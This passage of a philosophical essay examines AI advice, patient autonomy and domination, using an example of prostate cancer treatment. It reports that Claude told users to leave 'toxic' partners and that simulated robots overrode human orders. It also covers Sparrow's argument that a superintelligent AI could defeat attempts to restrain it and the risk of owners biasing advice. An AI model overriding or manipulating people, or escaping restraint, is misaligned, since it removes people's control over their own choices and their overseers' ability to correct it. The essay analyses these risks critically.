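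The paper opens with a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised them for months, promised him a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, and named a place to sign it, but nobody came. The chatbot's main fault was making things up, so a more relevant example is Ji's student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI also removes many of the entry-level jobs the degree used to lead to. Ji does not measure whether AI advice changes what people want, so the paper gives a reason to look for this effect rather than evidence of it.

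Some of Ji's recommendations would be sensible anyway. A system should state which values its recommendation assumes and what it can't predict, and it should keep alternatives visible until the person makes an irreversible commitment. It should tell the man with prostate cancer that he can usually switch from surveillance to surgery later, but that surgery can't be reversed.

### How a prediction can change a choice

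An AI system may affect people's choices just by seeming able to predict them. Naito and Shirado tested this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* with 1,305 participants in four experiments. They adapted Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were already fixed when the participant chose, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. In the comparison groups, a random device determined what went into Box B.

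| Experiment | Took only Box B, random device | Took only Box B, AI prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First (200 people) | 26% | 41% |
| Second (601 people) | 15% | 42–45% |

Across both experiments, the AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the guaranteed dollar by 3.39. Naito and Shirado conclude that over 40% of participants treated the AI as able to predict them. But some people also gave up the dollar when the device was random, so the AI changed the choice of roughly 15 to 30 people in every 100.

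They don't call this irrational. Someone who treats their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted might expect to find $3 by taking only Box B. That earns more on average than taking both boxes if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time, but participants in the second experiment estimated its accuracy at about 62%. At that rate, Box B alone is worth $1.86 on average and both boxes are worth $2.14. People who took one box and people who took both also gave similar estimates, so belief in the AI's accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

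The effect also occurs when a human expert makes the prediction. In imagined situations such as a job interview, participants gave up the sure gain in 27% of cases when an AI had made a prediction, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when nobody had. In the last experiment, participants played five rounds and saw the results. Of those the system always predicted would take both boxes, 31% took only Box B in the final round and so earned nothing in that round.

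These experiments show that believing in a predictor can change what people choose, but not that it changes what they value. Participants rarely said they chose an option because they preferred it. The AI made no real predictions, the choices were about a few dollars or imaginary situations, and nobody checked whether participants thought differently a month later. A prediction could have a more lasting effect in a hard choice. If the man hears that the system predicts he will choose surgery, leans that way as a result, and then commits to it, on Chang's account he would have gained a reason he might not otherwise have had.

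### Value judgments that people hand over

For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues had AI classifiers rate 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude is an assistant made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. One scale measured how far users delegated moral judgments or the understanding of their own values. Regularly asking for verdicts such as "tell me if I'm a good person" counted as moderate, and systematically outsourcing moral judgment counted as severe.

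Severe cases were rare, occurring in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues also looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs or take over their personal decisions. Moderate and severe cases of all three kinds together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on health and wellness. In one group of severe cases, users repeatedly asked whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude called the partner "toxic" and told the users to leave, and they seldom pushed back.

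In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for these problems got a higher share of positive ratings than average. This may be because people like being told what to think, or because these conversations helped them in other ways. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that asked for their own view. The share of positive ratings was well below average when a conversation showed signs that the user had made a value judgment or taken an action that wasn't true to their values, often because these users had expressed regret.

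Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they can't say whether anyone's judgment got weaker over time. They found no user in the main sample whose value judgments had visibly become inauthentic, but they could have detected this only if the user said something to suggest it in the same conversation. Someone whose priorities had drifted in the way McCord describes would probably agree with the advice and rate it highly.

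To test the developmental claim, researchers would need to follow the same people for a year or more. They could randomly assign some to an assistant that recommends options and others to one that asks for their reasons first. They could then have everyone make several important choices without help.

### When delegation does little harm

People already delegate many choices without obvious harm. A man who lets his wife plan their holidays and his pharmacist pick the brand of his pills doesn't seem to lose his judgment, and may have more attention left for what he cares about. The developmental claim is about practice over a lifetime, so it is a poor reason not to delegate a particular decision. Raskoff likewise thinks steering people matters little when the stakes are low, as with the choice of breakfast, and worries about what the paper calls *momentous* choices, which are both hard and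 important.

Most people face few momentous choices, so they have to practice on small ones. If Mill is right that the ability to choose, like a muscle, improves with use, someone who has delegated every small decision for years may be badly prepared for the choices that follow a cancer diagnosis. People surely don't need to make every small decision themselves, but how many they need to make is unknown.

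The developmental claim applies even less to a dying patient. Suppose a woman with a few weeks to live has to choose between more chemotherapy, which probably won't work, and hospice care. Practice in choosing would prepare her for decisions she won't have to make. The constitutive claim still applies to her, because her choice may settle whether her last weeks are for fighting the disease or for being comfortable with her family. That is a reason to offer her the choice, but not to make her work through her values when she is exhausted. Chang allows that drifting can be rational, and Raskoff accepts that a patient's other interests can outweigh formative autonomy.

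AI could also give people more practice at choosing. A system could ask the man for his reasons before it showed him a recommendation, argue for the treatment he was leaning against, or tell him that his answers so far favored neither option. Mill's argument against letting others choose for you still allows them to help you think. It is less certain that companies will build such systems, since users tend to rate more directive conversations highly. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score responses in training, and found that choosing the responses it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were.

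The same patient could use an AI system in both ways. If he needs an antibiotic after his biopsy, he can ask it which one to take. When he has to decide about surgery, he can ask it to question him first and withhold its prediction until he has reached his own answer.

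## Power over the person and the risk of unchecked error

Either way, the man can ignore the AI system. Suppose the hospital instead let the system order surgery or surveillance over his objection. Some objections to this arrangement concern his standing, because he would live under someone else's power and the hospital would be treating him as less than an equal. Others concern error and abuse, because the system might be wrong about him, or somebody might misuse it, without anyone noticing. People often treat these objections as one, but better evidence about the system could answer only those about error and abuse.

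### A master who never interferes

*Domination* means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if they never use that power badly. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who has done most to develop the idea, traces it to ancient Rome, where a slave with a kind master was still a slave. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) gives the modern example of an employer who can legally fire people at will. An employee may do as she likes for thirty years, but only because the employer lets her, even if the employer would rather not have that power.

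Pettit compares this account of freedom with those of Thomas Hobbes and Isaiah Berlin. The table applies all three to a hospital with a perfectly accurate value model.

| Account | What makes the man unfree | The hospital bars only treatments he would never choose | The hospital bars nothing, but could bar any treatment at will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | An obstacle to what he wants to do | Free | Free |
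| Berlin | Interference by others with any of his options | Unfree | Free |
| Pettit | Another's power to interfere with any of his options | Unfree | Unfree |

The model's accuracy protects the man's freedom only on Hobbes's account. Berlin objected that, on this account, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. He compared options to doors and argued that a person is free only if all of them are open, including those he will never try. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them.

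Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's account to AI far more intelligent than people. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Many researchers have since asked how to make such an AI friendly. Sparrow thinks that even if they succeeded completely, we would be unfree, because we would depend on the AI's goodwill as a pet depends on its owner's.

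One reply is that a friendly AI could ask people what they wanted and do only that. Sparrow answers that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". Whoever holds power must justify using it, and people must be able to stop them if the justification fails. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but a superintelligent AI could presumably defeat any attempt to restrain it. Another reply is that engineers could guarantee that the AI would never want to harm us. Sparrow objects that it could still harm us if it did want to, and that freedom would require an AI that was unable to act against our interests. He doubts that anyone could build one, and if its aims could never change, a mistaken idea of our interests might become permanent. He concludes that we have strong reason to halt research that could lead to superintelligence.

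A hospital's treatment system is much less powerful, since a court or the hospital's managers could switch it off, but the patient can't. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) describes a test for this kind of power, suggested by the philosopher Niko Kolodny. An agent has power over someone if the agent's decision to interfere would succeed while everyone else's intentions stayed the same. If the staff carry out whatever treatment the system orders, it has power over the patient. It doesn't if his urologist must also agree and she refuses to operate on anyone who objects. Some people will deny that software has a will of its own. In that case, the hospital or company that sets the system's rules would dominate the patient, which is no better for him.

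Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us but doubts that this would be so bad. If it were, we should also hope that God doesn't exist, since nobody could restrain a perfectly good God either. Luck suggests that we shouldn't want to be completely free. If humans, corrupted by luxury, were about to destroy every alien civilization that might threaten them, an AI that could stop them would be better than one that couldn't. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should keep some power that their children can't control, because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy.

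These examples show that domination can be worth accepting, but they involve protecting somebody else or looking after someone too young to decide. Luck acknowledges that children are vulnerable in ways that adults aren't. The man with prostate cancer is a capable adult, and the choice mainly affects him.

Simpson's own, more fundamental objection is that freedom as Pettit defines it is impossible for anyone who lives among other people. On Pettit's account, other people's good intentions aren't enough to make anyone free. Simpson describes a Dalit, a member of India's lowest caste group, drawing water from a well that upper castes also use. Within living memory, villagers lynched Dalits for this. Even if everyone in his village now sincerely rejects caste, they could still change their minds and attack him together, so on that account he remains unfree. The same is true of anyone with neighbors.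 Simpson concludes that freedom has to depend partly on other people's virtue.

If so, a defender of the AI system could say that the man already relies on other people's goodwill, and that the system's goodwill may be more dependable. But Pettit accepts that domination varies with how easily someone could interfere. The villagers would have to act together to turn against the Dalit, while the hospital's system could change the man's treatment with one order. The man has reason not to want more domination, even if nobody can escape it entirely.

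### Whether a power he can take back still dominates him

The man might have given the system this power himself. Simpson recounts an example of Pettit's in which someone who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet. The friend promises not to return it until 24 hours after he asks. If he asks for the key and she refuses to return it that night, she interferes with his choice but doesn't dominate him, because she is following his instructions. She would dominate him if she had taken the key on her own initiative, for his own good, and imposed the same delay.

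So the system doesn't dominate a patient who lets it choose his treatment on terms he has set and can cancel. A short wait before the cancellation takes effect doesn't change this if he asked for the wait. But he must be able to cancel in practice. Pettit's employee can presumably resign, yet her employer still dominates her, perhaps because she can't afford to lose the job. The patient would be in a similar position if the only hospital in his region treated only patients who accepted the system's decisions. He also might not be able to cancel if the system had to approve his cancellation, since it might conclude that he didn't mean it.

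Pettit's *eyeball test* is a practical way to check whether people are free. They pass if they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The man could ask himself whether he would feel safe telling the hospital that its system had misunderstood him. If he had reason to keep quiet for the sake of his next appointment, his right to cancel would do little to protect him.

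Some of the system's rules, such as which treatment it offers by default, would apply to every patient, so no individual could control them. Pettit proposes a *tough-luck test* for governments, whose laws raise the same problem. People who lose out under a law should be able to see the result as bad luck rather than as a sign that those in power are hostile or indifferent to them. To be able to see it that way, citizens need an equal share of control over the lawmakers, including independent sources of information and ways to challenge decisions. Patients would similarly need some control over who wrote the system's rules and who audited it.

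### Whether overriding him insults him

The other worry about standing is that overruling someone for their own good is insulting. Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, explains two influential versions. Seana Shiffrin thinks people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgment or action for someone else's, on a matter that is the other person's to control, because they consider theirs superior. She thinks this fails to respect the other person's capacity to judge or act, or their control over their own affairs. Jonathan Quong thinks paternalists try to benefit someone because they doubt that person's ability to look after their own interests well, and so treat them as having a lower status.

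In Fox's example, Angus is trying to quit smoking. His brother Malcolm expects him to fail, so every morning Malcolm buys the local shops' entire stock of Angus's favorite brand. Malcolm violates none of Angus's rights, and the plan may well work, but he treats Angus like a child.

This is harder to call an insult when the low opinion of his judgment is true. If good evidence shows that the AI system understands the man's values better than he does, his urologist doesn't seem to wrong him just by believing it. People can be equals without being equally good judges, and everyone reasons badly at times. If the system is better than *every* patient, its superiority doesn't rank him below other people, since even the urologist would be in the same position if she became ill.

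But the evidence bears on only part of Shiffrin's list. It may show that the man is a worse judge than the system, but it can't show that his treatment isn't his to control. In another of Shiffrin's examples, an audience member at a philosophy conference is making a mess of an important question, and a colleague cuts in and asks it better. The colleague is right about how badly he was doing, but it was still his turn to speak. Similarly, the urologist can tell the man that the system understands him better than he does without insulting him, but she would insult him if she took the decision away for that reason.

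So the insult can't establish the man's right to decide. Someone who doubts he has that right will also doubt that overruling him disrespects it. For those who already accept the right, the insult explains why violating it can hurt even when the treatment turns out well.

A rule that applied to every patient would address Scanlon's worry about ranking one person below another, but only if it covered everyone in practice. If the hospital's directors kept choosing their own treatments, other patients could reasonably conclude that the hospital regarded them as inferior.

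Fox doubts that paternalism involves any special insult. On this view, it is an ordinary failure of respect, made less serious by the paternalist's concern for the person. Malcolm can at least say he acted for Angus's sake. A hospital's system is more like another of Fox's examples, an impartial utilitarian who interferes with people to maximize total happiness and cares about none of them in particular. If the system has no concern for the man, that partial excuse doesn't apply, although the people who built it might have a weaker version.

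### How a value model can go wrong unnoticed

These objections apply even if the system makes no mistakes. If it does make mistakes, they may be hard to spot. A scan can show that a surgeon left part of a tumor behind, but it can't show that a patient got a treatment that didn't suit his values.

| What goes wrong | How it could affect the man | Why nobody might notice |
|---|---|---|
| The system has the wrong target | It aims for contentment in two years, but he cares more about his marriage | He gets used to the result and reports that he is content |
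| The data are old | It learned his priorities when he drove a van for a living, and he has since retired | Its predictions still fit his records |
| The owner has an interest | The hospital earns more from surgery, so the system leans toward it in close cases | Each recommendation looks reasonable |
| The same mistake affects many people | It treats every man's dread of an untreated cancer as a bias | Other doctors get their second opinions from the same system |
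| A prediction makes itself come true | It tells him that he will want surgery, and the clinic books it | He agrees, which counts as a correct prediction |

An owner's influence could be too small to detect. Suppose a hospital treats 200 men a year, of whom 60 would choose surgery after neutral advice. If the system persuades 6 more, no single patient's advice will look wrong, and the yearly number would vary by about that much by chance. Sunstein warns that self-interested actors could use AI advisers to exploit people's ignorance and biases. Greater accuracy makes this worse, because a system that can predict what the man fears can also predict which facts to mention first to sway him. Pettit counts misleading someone about an option as interfering with their choice, so this abuse also affects the man's standing.

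Second opinions are less useful when both advisers tend to make the same mistakes. If two urologists each have a 20% chance of overlooking what matters most to a patient, and their mistakes are independent, both will overlook it only 4% of the time. If both rely on the same value model, the figure could be as high as 20%. The model may also repeatedly make mistakes about the same kind of patient. It could be right about most men but wrong about nearly everyone whose religion or work was rare in its training data, with little effect on its average accuracy.

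When a model's predictions influence patients' choices, the model looks more accurate than it is. Suppose it predicts surgery for 100 men, only 50 of whom would have chosen surgery without hearing the prediction. If another 20 choose surgery because of the prediction, the hospital will record an accuracy of 70%. A shift this large is plausible, since Naito and Shirado's experiments found shifts of about the same size, although little was at stake in them. Researchers can avoid this problem in a trial by hiding the predictions from patients, but a clinic that gives recommendations can't.

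### Refusal as a check

The man's power to refuse protects him against many of these failures because he can act on information the system lacks, such as a retirement that his records don't show. He can also stop a mistake before anyone operates, without having to prove what caused it. If many men with the same background refuse the same recommendation, their refusals may reveal a fault that the auditors missed.

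Some refusals will be mistakes, so this check also causes errors. In the worked example, the system chose correctly for 76 of every 100 men and wrongly for 24. Suppose the men refuse 60% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every man who refuses a wrong recommendation gets the right treatment, and every man who refuses a right one gets the wrong treatment. Refusals then correct about 14 mistakes and cause about 8 new ones, so wrong decisions fall from 24 to about 17.

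With these refusal rates, letting men refuse improves the average result until the system is right about 86% of the time. After that, refusals block more good recommendations than bad ones. If the mistakes men catch are twice as harmful as the ones they cause by refusing, refusal remains worthwhile until the system is right about 92% of the time. These figures are invented, but in general, the more accurate a system is, the less reason its errors provide to let people refuse.

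The check also depends on how the hospital handles refusals. Suppose it honors only those that the value model rates as reasonable. If the model has no record that the man has retired, it may classify his refusal as another mistake. The simulated robots in the study by Milli and colleagues failed similarly when they overrode orders that didn't fit their model of what people cared about. A model that judges refusals of its own recommendations will tend to approve only those it could almost have predicted, which do the least to correct its errors.

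The hospital's records could also hide the failure. If staff classified every refusal as the patient's error, the system would appear to be right every time. They would learn much more by recording the man's reasons in his own words and asking someone who hadn't seen the prediction to review them. They could also follow up the men who refused and compare their outcomes with the system's predictions.

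### When refusing becomes difficult

People may also stop refusing advice, even though they still formally can. In the essay *When Medical AI Works Well*, de Melo-Martín (2026), a philosopher who works in a medical school, argues that some of medical AI's most important effects may come from its successes. A doctor can still reject a trusted system's recommendation, but she will probably have to explain why, whereas nobody will ask her to explain agreeing. If the patient does badly, she shares the responsibility with the hospital and the vendor if she followed the recommendation, but may look reckless if she rejected it.

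This could change her advice. Suppose she believes the recommended treatment goes badly for 20% of patients like hers and the alternative for 10%, but she gets three times as much blame for a bad result if she has rejected the recommendation. If the blame for a bad result after following the system counts as 1, her expected blame is 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 if she follows it and 0.10 × 3 = 0.30 if she doesn't, so she can reduce her expected blame by recommending the treatment she believes is twice as likely to go badly.

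The essay is mostly about doctors, but de Melo-Martín also describes how information can become an obligation for patients. A healthy person with a high risk score may feel irresponsible for declining more tests. The man with prostate cancer could likewise face pressure from his wife, his urologist and perhaps his insurer, who might ask how he could ignore the information. He would still sign the form himself, but refusing would take much more confidence than agreeing.

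Suppose this pressure reduces refusals of wrong recommendations from 60% to 20%, and refusals of right ones from 10% to 5%. The men would then correct about 5 of the system's 24 mistakes and cause about 4 new ones, so the check would achieve almost nothing. De Melo-Martín doesn't measure such an effect, and it would matter less if the system made few mistakes. The danger is greatest where people trust the system more than its accuracy justifies, for example when a good average record leads doctors to dismiss objections from a group of patients for whom the system works badly.

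### Comparing whole arrangements

A defender of the system can fairly reply that human choices are also open to error and manipulation. Preselected answers influenced the advance directives in Halpern's experiments. Miss T refused blood after being alone with her mother, and the psychiatric patient in Lidz's study heard that somebody would soon take the last bed. Long before AI, some surgeons earned more by operating. We therefore have to compare complete arrangements, not just list the ways a value model can fail. The comparison should include who gives the information, how easily each party can object, and what happens when something goes wrong.

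The table shows how many of every 100 men would get the right treatment, using the invented figures from this example and the earlier ones.

| Arrangement | If the system alone is right 76% of the time | If it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The man decides, with a fairly good understanding of the facts | 72 | 72 |
| The system decides, and he can't refuse | 76 | 90 |
| The system recommends, but refusing is difficult | 77 | 87.5 |
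| The system recommends, and refusing is easy | 83 | 87 |
| The man decides, with the facts fully explained | 85.5 | 85.5 |

With the weaker system, the two best arrangements both leave the final decision to him. With the better system, letting the system decide works best, though only by a few men in every 100. In that case, someone who objected to letting the system decide only because of the risk of error would have to support it.

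The table leaves out two considerations that favor refusal. An individual's bad decision harms mainly that individual, while a fault or a dishonest instruction in a shared system could harm thousands of patients before anyone found it. Refusals also give the hospital evidence it can use to improve the system, which it would lose if nobody could refuse. A more reliable system would weaken both considerations, but slowly, because people would need to know that it was still reliable after each update.

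### What verification can and can't change

Each failure has a possible remedy. Developers can publish the goals they built the system to pursue. Patients can inspect and correct the system's record of their values. Auditors who aren't paid by the system's owner can look for bias across many hospitals, where even a small bias would show up, and doctors can get second opinions from a separately built model. If checks like these keep finding little wrong, people should have less reason to worry about error and abuse.

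It will probably shrink faster for forecasts of satisfaction, which auditors can check, than for claims about what the man would want after ideal reflection. Accuracy alone isn't enough, since an owner can misuse a very accurate model.

Verification does not ease the worries about standing in the same way. An audit might show that a system would overrule the man only for his own good, but the system would still be able to overrule him. Only changing who controls the system would alter that.

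| | He can refuse and cancel | The system can overrule him |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable system | Risk of error, but no domination | Both |
| Verified system | Little of either | Domination, with little risk of error |

People will disagree about the important case, the verified system that can overrule the patient. Those who object to power only when someone might misuse it will have no objection left. But anyone who accepts Pettit's account, or the right that Feinberg defends, will still object, even if the system has a longer record of correct decisions. The hospital could meet this objection by letting the patient refuse, though this would lead to a few more wrong treatments.
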